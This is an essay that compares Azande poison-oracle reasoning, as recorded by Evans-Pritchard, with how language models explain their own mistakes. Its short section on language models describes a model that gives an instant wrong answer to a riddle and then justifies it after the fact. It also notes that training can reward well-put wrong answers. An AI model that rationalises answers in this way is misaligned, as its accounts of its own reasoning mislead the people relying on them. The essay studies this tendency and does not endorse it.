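# Zande oracle reasoning and how language models account for their own errors

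## What does a reader need to know about the Azande and about language models?

The Azande are a people of Central Africa. When the British anthropologist Edward Evan Evans-Pritchard lived among them in the 1920s, they asked oracles serious questions, such as who was making a relative ill. They relied most on benge, the poison oracle, in which a man gave poison to a fowl, put a question to the poison, and took the bird's death or survival as the answer. Sometimes two answers contradicted each other, or later events contradicted one of them. Azande could see when an oracle had erred, but they explained what had gone wrong on that occasion and went on trusting oracles.

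Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also make mistakes, and they can produce fluent reasons for a wrong answer. Philosophers and social theorists have long used the Azande as their standard example of a belief system that contrary evidence does not change. So anyone who likens a model to the Azande is claiming that the model's explanations protect something from contrary evidence. Checking that claim requires some knowledge of both the Azande and language models.

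### The Azande and Evans-Pritchard's fieldwork

Zande country extends across what are now South Sudan, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Revisiting the Azande* (Lombard, Braak and Hillary, 2024) describes it before colonial rule as a set of loosely connected, expanding kingdoms in which one clan, the Avongara, was dominant. France, Belgium and Britain divided the region around 1900. Gbudwe, a king who refused to collaborate with the British, died in disputed circumstances in 1905. Evans-Pritchard worked mainly in the British part. The people he met grew millet and ground-nuts, hunted, and gathered termites for food. They lived in scattered homesteads rather than villages, partly because they believed witchcraft was less dangerous at a distance.

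Evans-Pritchard read history at Oxford and then trained in anthropology at the London School of Economics. According to the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Edward Evan Evans-Pritchard (1902-1973)*, he reached the Azande in late 1926 through his teacher C. G. Seligman's contacts in the colonial administration, and he finished his Zande work in 1930. By his own count, he spent twenty months among them. In the resulting book, *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), he acknowledged that the government of the Anglo-Egyptian Sudan had paid most of the costs. The original has 558 pages, but most readers know it through a 1976 abridgement that is less than half as long and omits much of the detail.

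The book uses the present tense, but it largely describes Zande life a few decades earlier, before colonial administrators arrived. Some practices had already changed by the time of the fieldwork. In *Witchcraft* (1935), a short paper that preceded the book, Evans-Pritchard notes that the British government did not recognise witchcraft as a possible cause of death, so witches no longer faced any penalty. Relatives of a dead man instead made vengeance magic, waited for someone in the neighbourhood to die, and asked the oracles whether the magic had killed that person. The book's photographs also show the effects of colonial rule. One, catalogued by the Pitt Rivers Museum as *Zande homestead in Government settlement*, shows a family sitting near a raised granary in a colonial government settlement.

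His evidence is well documented for fieldwork this old. The catalogue of the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Evans-Pritchard Papers* lists a large number of texts in Zande, many under the names of the men who supplied them (Kamanga, Kisanga and Mekana appear repeatedly). It also lists his own copy of the 1937 book, interleaved with the Zande originals of the passages he had translated. Scholars can therefore compare his translations with what people told him, though he chose the passages and built the system out of them himself.

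### What witchcraft explains

Evans-Pritchard says at the start that he did not believe in witches. He wanted to know what the belief did for people who held it. Azande distinguished witchcraft from sorcery. A sorcerer performs magic to hurt someone, while a witch does harm through a power in the witch's own body, out of hatred, envy or greed. Azande found witchcraft ordinary rather than eerie. A man might well blame it if game was scarce or his wife was sulky, and he would be annoyed at whoever had done it. A man whom the oracles named as a witch would usually say that he was sorry and had known nothing about it, and blow out some water as a sign of goodwill. This settled the matter unless the witchcraft had killed someone.

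Evans-Pritchard's chapter *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events* argues that Azande who explained misfortunes by witchcraft also understood ordinary causes. Its best-known example is a granary. A Zande granary was a heavy structure of beams and clay on wooden supports, and people sat under it in the heat of the day. Occasionally an old one collapsed and injured them. Azande knew that termites ate the supports and that the people were there to get out of the sun. A European would call it a coincidence that the granary fell while those people were beneath it. A Zande also asked why it fell on them at that moment, when it might have fallen at any time over several years, and explained this by witchcraft.

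The same reasoning turns up in smaller accidents. A boy cut his foot on a tree stump and the cut festered. Evans-Pritchard told him that he had been careless and that the stump had grown there naturally. The boy agreed about the stump, but said that he had been watching for stumps, as everyone did, and that cuts normally close quickly. He thought something had to explain why this time was different from what usually happened to him.

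Azande used a comparison from hunting to explain how the two kinds of cause were related. Hunters divided an animal's meat between the first man to spear it and the second, and they counted both as having killed it. Azande called witchcraft the *umbaga*, the second spear. If an elephant killed a man, the elephant was the first spear and witchcraft was the second.

Evans-Pritchard says Azande talked mostly about the second cause, witchcraft, because it was the one they could do something about. Nobody could reprimand a buffalo, but a witch was a neighbour whom the oracles could name and people could ask to stop. When there was already somebody to hold responsible, Azande did not blame witchcraft. If one Zande murdered another with a spear, they put the killer to death and did not look for a witch. A thief or an adulterer could not plead bewitchment either. Evans-Pritchard once heard a man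 blame witchcraft for a lie he had told, and everyone present laughed.

Witchcraft did not excuse bad workmanship either. If a pot cracked in the firing because the potter had left a pebble in the clay, people blamed the pebble, and if a beginner's stool split, they blamed the beginner. In the passages of his 1937 book reprinted in *Defining Magic* (Otto and Stausberg, 2013), Evans-Pritchard states the general rule that public opinion blames witchcraft for a failure only after ruling out technical error. He argues that it could hardly be otherwise, since no young man would learn to carve a bowl if he blamed all his mistakes on witches. Kisanga, a skilled woodcarver, reasoned the same way after soaking some grain for beer and covering it with leaves against the sun. He had done his part properly and the rest was outside his control, and he picked up his spear to go home, remarking that "it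 is only witchcraft that can harm it now".

Evans-Pritchard's own cases show that the rule is looser than it sounds, though. It describes the opinion of bystanders. The person who suffered the loss was likely to blame witchcraft whatever the neighbours thought, and when the loss was grave enough the neighbours agreed. One man set fire to his thatch by holding up a bunch of burning straw inside his hut to look at his beer. This looks like carelessness, but he and Evans-Pritchard's Zande companions were all convinced that witchcraft was behind it, because hundreds of people inspected their beer this way every year without burning anything down. So Azande did have the idea of an avoidable error and applied it readily to a broken water-pot, but much less readily to a disaster, and least of all to a disaster of their own.

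### Disconfirmation, core beliefs and auxiliary assumptions

A result *disconfirms* a belief when it gives a reason to hold that belief less firmly, which is weaker than disproving it. Disconfirmation is harder to identify than it looks, because most beliefs lead to predictions only when combined with other assumptions.

A woman trusts her grandmother's bread recipe. Her *core belief* (C), the general belief at stake, is that the recipe works. To predict how this morning's loaf will turn out, she must also assume that the yeast is alive, that the oven is as hot as its dial indicates, and that she weighed the flour correctly. These are her *auxiliary assumptions* (together, A). If C and A are both true, the loaf rises. The loaf comes out flat, so C and A are not both true. She can't tell by logic alone whether to give up the recipe or blame the yeast.

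She may well be right to blame the yeast, and she can check by stirring some from the same packet into warm sugared water and watching for froth. But she might blame the yeast this week, the oven next week and the flour the week after, without checking any of them or counting the flat loaves. Then no result will ever count against the recipe, and her core belief is *insulated from disconfirmation*. Otto and Stausberg call what Evans-Pritchard found among the Azande "immunity to falsification", and note that it became one of the big issues in the debate over rationality in the 1960s and 1970s.

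The core Zande belief is that the poison oracle tells the truth when nothing interferes with it. The auxiliary assumptions include that the poison is in good condition and that nobody at the consultation has broken a taboo. Evans-Pritchard called the Azande's explanations for a failed consultation *secondary elaborations*. According to Lombard and colleagues, people had reasons ready for why a test could fail this time and still be valid overall.

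However, this vocabulary is the analyst's. Evans-Pritchard found it useless to ask Azande what they thought about witchcraft in general, so he pieced the principles together from dozens of particular cases. No Zande gave him a list of conditions under which oracles are reliable. Saying that Azande held a core belief about the oracle mostly means that they kept consulting it and acted on its answers.

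### Language models

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a piece of text as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). To write a reply, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. A chatbot writes everything this way, including its apologies and its explanations of its own mistakes.

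The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey for policymakers, describes the stages in which developers set the weights. In *pre-training*, they run the network on an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of chips or more. The result, a *base model*, continues whatever text it gets in a plausible way. The procedure does not mark which sentences in the training text are true.

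*Post-training* makes the base model more like an assistant. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, and they use *reinforcement learning*, which makes rewarded outputs more likely in future. The reward may depend on people's judgments of the outputs, or on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes a set of tests. People may prefer an answer that is wrong but well put. Checking the final answer can detect that error, but it doesn't assess the reasons given for the answer.

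The comparison with the Azande depends a good deal on what a model retains. During a conversation, the program feeds the whole exchange back into the network at each turn. If a user objects to an answer, the network receives the question, its own earlier answer and the objection as one text, and continues from there. The weights do not change, so the model itself keeps nothing of the conversation after it ends. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of the character it intends its model Claude to have, lists among Claude's differences from a human being that it can lack persistent memory and can run as many instances at once.

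The product built around a model may do more than the model alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from the system people use, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, web access and other components. Some systems save notes from earlier conversations and insert them into new ones. Developers also collect feedback from users and later train on some of it. Without something like this, one user's correction has no effect on what the next user gets. A Zande householder, by contrast, could remember last month's consultation and discuss it with the men who had been there.

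Many current models also write out a *chain of thought*, reasoning that comes before the final answer. Developers train them to do this because it helps with hard problems. The model can break a task into steps and use the text of each step to compute the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought immediately answers "sugar cube" and then justifies it line by line, saying, for example, that sugar looks dark once it is in coffee and that people keep it on a high shelf. A model with a chain of thought works through the clues first, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and then answers "coffee beans".

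The defence of the sugar cube came after the answer, so it cannot have helped produce it. The reasoning about coffee beans came before the answer and was part of the network's input for it, so it could have shaped the answer. Finding out whether it did requires an experiment, such as altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

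## How did the poison oracle work, and what did Azande say when it failed?

Azande checked the poison oracle by putting the same question to a second fowl, and Evans-Pritchard estimated that the two answers contradicted each other about half the time. His account of the procedure and its failures fills two chapters of the 1976 abridgement, which appeared in Portuguese as *Bruxaria, oráculos e magia*. He based most of it on what he saw. He kept his own supply of poison, let neighbours bring their fowls to it, and ran his household by the verdicts, which he found as good a way of managing his affairs as any other. He had to rely on what people told him for a few matters, including how men gathered the poison (he set out for the Belgian Congo to watch, but went home with malaria and dysentery) and how, in earlier times, people had occasionally drunk it themselves.

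Nobody can repeat his observations now. Markó reports in *Deaths by guns will never outnumber magic* that benge has disappeared and Azande have adopted a neighbouring people's oracle, *dabaya*. Its operator cuts a chicken's throat and reads the verdict from where the bird dies and the position of its carcass.

### The poison and the taboos

The poison came from a forest creeper. *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, the Pitt Rivers Museum's catalogue entry for one of Evans-Pritchard's photographs, describes it as a strychnine-type poison made from the root. Azande did not think of it as a poison in this sense. They believed the creeper became benge only when people who had kept certain taboos prepared it and used it in the customary way. Evans-Pritchard asked one man what would happen if an operator kept dosing a fowl that ought to live. The man supposed the fowl would eventually burst, but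 he would not accept that the extra poison would kill it unless somebody suddenly reversed the question so that the right answer required a death.

Some old men ate the poisoned fowls afterwards. When Evans-Pritchard objected, people asked him what harm the poison could do to a man if nobody was asking it anything. But they tried to clean the poison out of the carcass first, which suggests they had some idea that it was also an ordinary poison.

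The taboos applied to anyone who came near benge. They forbade sex, elephant meat, fish, smoking hemp, and two vegetables that turn slimy in cooking, one of them okra. Men generally abstained from sex for five or six days beforehand and from the foods for three or four, but estimates differed and many men abstained for less time. A man who was asked to handle the poison but had recently had sex would say that he had eaten okra, and everyone understood what he meant. The safest choice was a person in mourning, often a boy between twelve and sixteen, who was already keeping the same taboos. Since nobody could watch his companions for five days, the men at a consultation had to trust one another, and a broken taboo was always a possible explanation if the poison failed.

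Consulting benge was the business of married men with households. Women could not operate it, and men avoided mentioning it in front of them. Poison and fowls were expensive, so a poor man had to persuade a relative or the prince's deputy to consult it for him. Evans-Pritchard thought control of the poison was one of the main sources of older men's power over younger men, because an older man could ask the oracle about a young man and accuse him of adultery based on its answer.

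### A consultation from start to finish

The men met at the edge of the cultivated land, usually at eight or nine in the morning. There they were out of sight of the homesteads and away from witches and people who had broken a taboo. Each man brought his fowls in a basket. It was best to catch them the night before, because chasing them through the gardens at dawn would let the whole neighbourhood know what he was planning, including any witch who wanted to interfere. Half-grown birds were the most suitable because, old men explained, full-grown fowls died too quickly, before the poison had heard the whole case.

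Evans-Pritchard distinguishes between the owner of the poison, the operator who gave it to the birds, and the questioner who spoke to it. The owner was often also the questioner. The operator cleared some ground, dug a small hole and lined it with a broad leaf to make a basin. He wetted the poison, which fizzed, and worked it into a paste with his fingertips. Then he gripped a fowl between his toes, turned a little grass brush in the paste, wrapped the brush in a leaf filter, and squeezed the liquid into the bird's beak. He jerked its head up and down until it swallowed.

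The questioner then began to address the poison inside the bird, and talked throughout except when giving instructions. After about two minutes the operator normally gave a second dose. A small fowl got two doses and a larger one three, and nobody had heard of a fowl getting more than four. In one of Evans-Pritchard's photographs, catalogued by the Pitt Rivers Museum, an operator called Windis sits with his arms folded and listens while Bawili, the questioner, speaks.

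The speech followed a fixed pattern but had no fixed wording. The questioner first stated the matter so that it called for a yes, and ended by telling the poison to kill the fowl. He then stated it so that it called for a no, and ended by telling the poison to spare the fowl. He kept alternating between the two. He laid out the facts as he would before a prince, starting a long way back and giving names, fathers' names and places. If he left something out, a bystander interrupted and he added it. He tapped the ground with a stick as he talked. To exclude a topic, such as witchcraft when he was asking about sorcery, he might pull up some grass, show it to the poison and throw it behind him.

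After the last dose the operator lifted the bird by its legs and shook it back and forth, and the questioner argued harder than before. Then the operator put it on the ground. A dying fowl had spasms, opened and closed its wings, and vomited. One that was going to live might wander off and scratch for food. The men could usually tell whether a fowl would live within two minutes of the operator picking it up. They cut a wing from a dead fowl as evidence of the verdict, and took the survivors home.

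### The double test

Whether a fowl's death meant yes or no depended on how the questioner had put the question, and a complete verdict required one fowl to die and another to live. The table shows how a husband tested whether a man, X, had committed adultery with his wife. He asked the poison to kill the first fowl if X was guilty. He then asked it to confirm its answer by sparing the second fowl if it had killed the first, or by killing the second if it had spared the first.

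| First fowl | Second fowl | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dies | Lives | Valid: X is guilty |
| Lives | Dies | Valid: X is innocent |
| Dies | Dies | Void |
| Lives | Lives | Void |

After a void result, the men had to ask again on another day. The rule prevented a batch of poison that killed everything or nothing from ever producing a valid verdict.

In practice Azande often used only one fowl. If it died at once, they might accept that as decisive and save the poison. After a single favourable answer, a man could get engaged and start paying the bride-price. He could leave the second test for months, but the girl would not come to live with him for good until he had done it. On minor matters it was enough to know that the poison was working. If four birds survived and a fifth died, each on an unrelated question, the men concluded that the poison could discriminate and accepted all five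 answers, though they had learned only that it sometimes killed. They insisted on both tests, however, for questions about relations between two people, above all when the matter might go to law.

### Eight questions, and not enough poison

Evans-Pritchard wrote out two sessions in full, and many of the questions concerned people connected with his own household. The first went like this.

| Question | Fowl | Answer |
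| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Should X keep the mourning taboos for Magadi until vengeance for Magadi's death is complete? | Dies | Yes |
| 2. If X keeps them, will he die as a result? | Dies | Yes |
| 3. Will Adiyambio, who has a deep ulcer, die if he stays in our settlement? | Lives | No |
| 4. Will Bamina die if he moves to the home he has just built? | Dies | Yes |
| 5. Will Bamina die if he stays in his old home? | Dies | Yes |
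| 6. Will Bamina die if he goes to live in Ndoruma's settlement? | Lives | No |
| 7. Was the oracle right that Bamina will not die there? | Lives | No |
| 8. Is either of two named men threatening Bamina with witchcraft or sorcery? | Dies | Yes |

The second fowl's result apparently contradicted the first, because it meant that X would die if he kept the taboos he had just been advised to keep. X had made magic against whoever killed Magadi, and careless handling could turn such magic on the man who sent it. Asking whether X would die was therefore also a check on the advice to carry on, since if he died in mourning he would never see the vengeance completed. One man said the answers conflicted because Magadi had died of leprosy, so nobody ought to avenge the death at all. The others rejected this. Evans-Pritchard does not report that they offered another explanation, and they went on to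 Adiyambio's ulcer.

The oracle's answers predicted that Bamina would die in his new home and also in his old one. Ndoruma's settlement looked safe at first, but then the confirming fowl lived when it should have died. Somebody suggested that the oracle was tired, like a chief who has been hearing cases for hours. Another man thought that it had foreseen a serious but not fatal misfortune for Bamina and was warning him this way. Taking the answers together, the men concluded that Bamina was in danger from someone, and they argued about who. Mbira said that it must be a sorcerer, because a witch would leave a man alone once he moved away and this enemy was following Bamina from place to place.

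So the men took the void result as a description of Bamina's enemy and used the next fowl to look for him. They named two suspects, Pilipili and a man who had once been married to Bamina's daughter and had taken back his bride-price. The choice of a former son-in-law fits the general practice Evans-Pritchard described in 1935, in which a man put to the oracles only the names of "those with whom one is on bad terms". The fowl died, which meant yes. Then the poison ran out, and the session ended with both men accused on the basis of one fowl's death, without a second test.

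The remark about the tired chief seems to conflict with Evans-Pritchard's firm statement in the same chapter that Azande did not think of the oracle as a person. The suggestion sounded absurd in Zande, because a person has hands, feet and a belly, and the poison was a thing. They had no theory of how a thing could hear questions and just said that it always had. The man who made the remark may have meant it only as a comparison, and it doesn't match any of the standard explanations for failure that Evans-Pritchard lists.

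He calls the second session entirely successful. Three men took turns asking questions, using eight fowls. Mekana learned that the bad influence on his wife came from her grandfather's household, and a later fowl confirmed it. A man whose mother was ill learned that one neighbour, Basa, was innocent and that another neighbour and the women of his household were to blame. Kisanga, who had been violently ill, had been told by the rubbing-board oracle (a small wooden instrument that Azande considered much less reliable) that a man named Sueyo was responsible, but the poison oracle cleared Sueyo. None of the poison oracle's answers conflicted with each other. But only Mekana's question was plainly tested twice that morning, so there were far fewer chances for an open contradiction than if every question had been tested on two fowls.

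### Contradictions and the suspicion of cheating

Evans-Pritchard's estimate that double tests contradicted themselves about half the time appears in a list of reasons for thinking that operators did not cheat, and he gives no count to support it. Chance alone would produce this rate, whereas an oracle that always answered truthfully would never contradict itself. Suppose that each fowl dies with probability *p* whatever the question is, independently of the others. A double test is void if both birds die, which has probability *p*², or if both live, which has probability (1 − *p*)². The sum of these is smallest when *p* is one half, where it equals one half. In the sixteen tests of the two recorded sessions, eight fowls died and eight lived.

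Under the same assumption, the double test has the merit of not favouring guilt over innocence when a batch of poison is strong. "Dies, then lives" and "lives, then dies" each have probability *p*(1 − *p*), so a strong batch only makes void results more common. John von Neumann later recommended the same method for getting a fair toss from a biased coin. It works only if both birds get the same treatment, but Evans-Pritchard noticed that operators sometimes gave fewer doses in the second test to save poison. Nobody measured the effect, but if fewer doses meant fewer deaths, the habit favoured "dies, then lives", which was the guilty verdict in the usual form of the question.

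Evans-Pritchard thought the operator was not fixing the result, though Europeans who heard about the varying doses tended to assume he was. The operator worked in front of interested men who sat a few metres away and told him what to do, and he seemed to know as little about the outcome as anyone else. Evans-Pritchard had watched fowls die when the operator would have wanted them to live, and the reverse. Operators had no guild secrets to keep, as most grown men knew how to do the job and often left it to boys. A man who could control the result would also hardly have let half the double tests end in contradiction.

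His other reasons depend on the Azande's sincerity. He argues that cheating would have been mad, because a man who forced the answer he wanted would miss the real witch and die, or marry a girl whom witchcraft was about to kill. This argument is convincing only if the man already believes in the oracle, and it applies better to someone asking about his own health than to someone with a grudge against a neighbour. He adds that Azande could not have imagined tampering with the dose, since they did not think the dose decided the result. But they did accuse people of cheating with the rubbing board.

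The doses he recorded in the second session support him. The three fowls that died had received one dose each, and the five that lived had received two each. Presumably the operator stopped when a bird was obviously dying and gave more to one that showed no effect. If operators were killing birds with extra poison, one would expect the birds that died to have received more doses than the survivors.

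Azande did recognise a different kind of fraud, in which a man whom the court had appointed to test an accusation skipped the oracle, killed a chicken himself and presented its wing as the verdict. Witnesses normally went with him to prevent this, and an accused man who suspected it could appeal to the king. Men also had some leeway in how they used the oracle, which Evans-Pritchard refuses to call cheating. Custom let a man choose the order of his questions and, to some extent, the number of doses, and a man who had got a favourable first answer liked to put off the second test as long as he could.

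David Zeitlyn, in *Spiders In and Out of Court, or, 'The Long Legs of the Law'*, suggests that benge's political importance was connected with the operator's lack of control over it and with its yes-or-no answers, which left less to interpret. That seems right for a test on a single fowl. But when the answers conflicted, as they did over Bamina, there was much more to interpret, and everyone present took part.

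### Eight explanations for a failure

*Bruxaria, oráculos e magia* lists eight secondary elaborations that Azande used to explain a failed oracle: the gatherers had picked the wrong variety of creeper, someone had broken a taboo, witchcraft was interfering, the owners of the forest where the creeper grew were angry, the poison was too old, ghosts were angry, sorcery was at work, or the men had used the poison up. To choose among these, Azande first looked at what the poison was doing to the birds.

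Sometimes the poison killed one fowl after another, whatever anyone asked. Azande called such poison foolish. If it was newly gathered, they concluded that the gatherers had taken it from *andegi*, a creeper that kills indiscriminately, instead of *nawada*. They wrapped it in leaves and hid it for some months to cool. If it was still foolish after that, they threw it away or tried to find out whether witchcraft was behind it. When an older packet that had worked well began to kill everything, they usually blamed witchcraft, and they did not blame the creeper.

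More often the poison killed nothing, and they called it weak or dead. After four medium-sized fowls in a row survived unharmed, the men stopped the session, and later they threw the poison out. The usual explanation was a broken taboo. By the 1920s many people bought their benge from Azande in the Belgian Congo, and any of the middlemen might have polluted it. A man who had gathered the poison himself and was sure he had kept the taboos might blame the owners of the ground it came from. Others seldom believed him, and Evans-Pritchard thought he was trying to escape responsibility. People occasionally said that ghosts had spoiled the poison because the gatherer had forgotten to give his father a share. Some said that benge weakened with age, but many denied this and insisted on another cause, such as witchcraft or a broken taboo.

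Azande all agreed that the poison wore out with use. Men saved what was left after a session and used it again, two to four times in all, depending on its quality. When it stopped working, they said it was finished and looked for no other reason.

Azande blamed witchcraft when a double test was void. If both fowls died, or if both lived when the same poison had already killed a bird that day, the poison was evidently strong enough, so something must have interfered with that answer. Azande supposed that a witch whom the question concerned was blocking the answer and had no interest in the other questions, so they usually carried on with the session unless there were several errors in a row. They also saw signs of witchcraft in the way a fowl died. To them, long, slow spasms probably meant that a witch was trying to influence the result, and a dying bird's sudden recovery meant that a bad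 influence was hanging over the operator.

Evans-Pritchard gives sorcery no symptom of its own. He mentions it alongside witchcraft as something that could have misled the oracle when later events proved a prediction wrong. Azande could also say that the answer had been correct when the men received it, because no witch was threatening the undertaking at the time, and that a witch had taken an interest afterwards.

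Azande had to choose an explanation that fit the way the poison had failed, which somewhat limited what they could blame. A man could not blame andegi if the poison killed nothing, and if he blamed it when the poison killed everything, he had to wait months and try again. Azande could blame witchcraft much more freely, for two deaths or two survivals, for an old packet that killed every bird, and occasionally for one that killed none. They sometimes checked for it by breaking off to ask the oracle whether witchcraft was troubling it. If the poison then killed a fowl after killing none, or spared one after killing all the others, they took this as a sign of witchcraft. But they only ever put this question to the packet they suspected.

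### Spearing the moon

Azande also tested their poison. They tried every new supply on fowls to make sure that some died and some lived. When a packet seemed too weak, they could tell the poison to kill the next fowl if the poison was good and to spare the fowl if the poison was useless. When they suspected that a packet was corrupt, they could ask it a silly question. On a night of full moon, one man gave poison to a fowl and told the poison to kill it if he was going to go up into the sky and spear the moon that day, and to spare it if he was not. If the fowl died, the poison was bad.

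The moon test is sensible in that everybody knows the right answer in advance, so it catches poison that kills whatever the question is. But the right answer is always that the fowl lives, so poison too weak to kill anything always passes. The challenge to a weak packet has the opposite fault, because poison that kills everything passes it. Using both tests would expose either kind of bad batch. Neither would reliably expose poison that killed half the fowls at random, which would pass the moon test half the time and both tests a quarter of the time.

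Azande would have had to ask the oracle many questions with known answers, some calling for the fowl to die and some for it to survive, and count how often the poison was right to find out whether a fowl's fate had anything to do with the question. The question of whether a man was about to spear the moon could have been the first of these. Azande used it instead to decide whether to keep a packet of poison, and when the fowl died they concluded that the packet was corrupt. They assumed that benge in good condition would give the right answer.

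## Why did repeated failures not weaken trust in oracles?

A Zande householder who consulted benge for thirty years must have seen many void tests. He could explain each of them, but having to explain so many might have made him suspicious. Evans-Pritchard discussed why it did not at the end of his chapter on the problems that the poison oracle raises, and again late in the 1937 book, where he listed twenty-two reasons why Azande did not see that their magic was futile. Otto and Stausberg reprint the list.

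The list is about medicines, the mostly vegetable substances that Azande used in magical rites. Evans-Pritchard says that some of the reasons apply only to the more important medicines, and others to mystical beliefs in general, by which he means beliefs in powers that nobody can observe. He states the reasons briefly, several overlap, and he doesn't try to show which mattered most. Some describe how a person thought about a failure, while others describe arrangements, such as who kept what secret, that would have hidden the evidence even from someone who thought differently.

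### Questions that experience could not easily check

Azande seldom asked the oracle for a prediction that events could plainly contradict. *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande* (Evans-Pritchard, 2005) lists the usual topics: witchcraft, illness, death, long journeys, mourning and vengeance, moving house, and large undertakings in farming or hunting. Nobody asked whether he would kill an antelope if he went hunting the next day. A hunter could have checked that answer by the following evening, and after a few months of such questions he could have counted how often the oracle was right. Evans-Pritchard thought Azande were following custom in what they asked, not deliberately avoiding awkward questions.

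When the oracle did give a definite warning, people acted on it and so never tested it. A man might ask whether he would die if he built his house in a certain place, or whether his son would die if a certain man sponsored the boy at his circumcision. If the answer was yes, he built somewhere else or found another sponsor. Presumably most of these warnings were false, since few people die because of where they live, but those who heeded them never found out.

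A favourable answer was easier to refute, because the man acted on it. But it usually concerned something that was likely to turn out well anyway. An answer that a girl would not die in the next few years, or that a crop of eleusine (a hardy millet) would succeed, was probably right.

The same was true of magic. Evans-Pritchard notes in his list that Azande made magic to bring rain in the rainy season and to hold it off in the dry season. They made hunting magic and then speared animals. They also claimed little for their magic. A man expected to catch plenty of termites without termite medicine and thought only that he would catch more with it. A brewer made his beer in the ordinary way and used a medicine to speed it up. To find out whether a medicine made any difference, someone would have had to leave it out sometimes and compare the results, but a man who used termite medicine used it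 every time.

Evans-Pritchard attributes this continued trust to Azande not being "experimentally inclined". That is hard to reconcile with his chapter on the oracle, where he says they did act experimentally within the limits of their mystical ideas. They tested packets of poison but did not compare outcomes with and without a medicine.

It was also unclear what would have counted as a wrong prediction. According to Evans-Pritchard, a man who asked about his health next month mainly wanted to know whether witchcraft was already hanging over him, so a bad answer described his present condition as much as his future. Men often just waited a few days and asked again, hoping that the influence had gone. If a man then stayed well, that did not contradict the first answer.

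Still, the choice of questions can't be the whole explanation. Zeitlyn's *Spiders In and Out of Court* describes divination among the Mambila of Cameroon, who put questions to a spider or a land crab under an old pot and read the answer from the leaf cards it disturbs. Learners practise on questions whose answers are easy to check, such as whether they will eat maize porridge today. Zeitlyn says this tests whether the crab is telling the truth and exercises the diviner's skill. Yet Mambila treat the results of this divination as authoritative evidence against people accused of witchcraft. So people can get wrong answers to easily checked questions and still trust the method, provided they blame the crab or the beginner.

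### Explanations that were ready before the failure

When Azande failed in spite of their practical knowledge, the reason "is known in advance", according to the passage that Otto and Stausberg reprint. An old man once advised Evans-Pritchard where to sow his ground-nuts. The young plants did not look healthy, and Evans-Pritchard suggested that the soil might be exhausted or of the wrong kind. The old man replied that the soil was excellent and that only witchcraft might spoil the plants. The ground-nuts did well, but if they had failed, the old man had already given the reason, and nobody would have had cause to doubt his judgment of soil.

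The poison oracle had the same protection. After a void test, Azande could choose from eight existing secondary elaborations and did not have to invent an explanation.

These explanations also strengthened belief in the oracle. Evans-Pritchard writes that, for Azande, noticing an error in one mystical notion "merely proves the correctness of another". If both fowls die in a double test, for example, the men conclude that a witch has interfered. They now have one more instance of witchcraft, and because they need an oracle chiefly to detect witchcraft, the failure gives them another reason to keep consulting it. In his chapter on the oracle, Evans-Pritchard goes further and says that Azande took its errors, like its valid verdicts, as proof that it was infallible. They reasoned that if the poison went wrong only because some power had interfered, it must be very accurate when nothing interfered.

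This reasoning assumes that the poison would otherwise have answered correctly. Strong poison would also be likely to kill both fowls without any witchcraft. So the void test is evidence of witchcraft only to someone who already trusts the oracle, and the test might have cast doubt on that trust.

### Doubt about one packet or one witch-doctor

In his list, Evans-Pritchard wrote that Azande recognised scepticism and even taught it, but directed it at certain medicines and magicians, which tended to strengthen their trust in the others. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology*, an Oxford paper on how to interpret other peoples' thought, takes an example from the 1937 book. If a witch-doctor, a specialist in diagnosing and fighting witchcraft, failed to cure someone, people might say that he was a fraud, but they never said that witch-doctors in general had no power.

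When people call a witch-doctor a fraud, his failures no longer count as failures of real witch-doctors, who therefore look more reliable. People can do this as often as they like, so the witch-doctors they still accept will always have a fairly good record.

When an oracle failed, people doubted the packet of poison. Evans-Pritchard observed that when a verdict seriously damaged a man's interests, the man did not readily accept it. He found some particular reason why this poison was wrong on this occasion, without dismissing oracles as nonsense. The same man might rely on the oracle's authority when it was useful to him. A husband could not easily forbid his wife to visit her parents, but he could say that the oracles advised against it, and then her parents couldn't object either.

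Azande who doubted one packet of benge, the oracle poison, did not go on to doubt benge in general. Evans-Pritchard argues that this was because they seldom had the relevant facts in mind together. A man used different pieces of his knowledge about the poison in different situations and had no reason to fit them together. Evans-Pritchard remarks that the contradictions became obvious only when an ethnographer wrote the pieces down side by side.

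His clearest example concerns witches. Azande believed that witchcraft was a substance in the body, which a man passed on to all his sons and a woman to all her daughters. Because members of a Zande clan are related through men, it seems to follow that if one man is a witch, all the men of his clan are. Azande understood this argument but rejected its conclusion. They did not have to face it in practice because they asked the oracle only whether a man was bewitching a particular person at the moment, not whether he was a witch. A man the oracle cleared might still be an inactive witch, so the verdicts did not conflict if it condemned one man and cleared his brother.

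The reasons so far are mostly about how people thought, and a more reflective householder might have thought differently. He had seen the void tests himself and could have counted them. But some of the other evidence against oracles and magic was held by people who would not have shown it to him. Zeitlyn argues that an account of how people reason in divination and an account of its social role limit each other, but neither settles the other. The Azande are a good example of why the two should be kept separate.

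### Vengeance magic and the families' secrets

When a man died, his relatives sent magic against a witch whose name they did not know, without first asking the oracle who had killed him. If they had asked first and then sent magic against the person named, that person would usually have gone on living, and they would have had to doubt either the magic or the oracle. Azande also used magic against unknown thieves and adulterers.

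According to Evans-Pritchard, the relatives consulted the oracle to choose a boy who would keep the taboos and a magician who would supply the medicines. They did not expect quick results, and if a neighbour died soon after the rites, they did not think the magic had killed him. From time to time they gave the magician beer so that he would revive the medicines and send them out again. The wait was rarely less than six months and could last two years.

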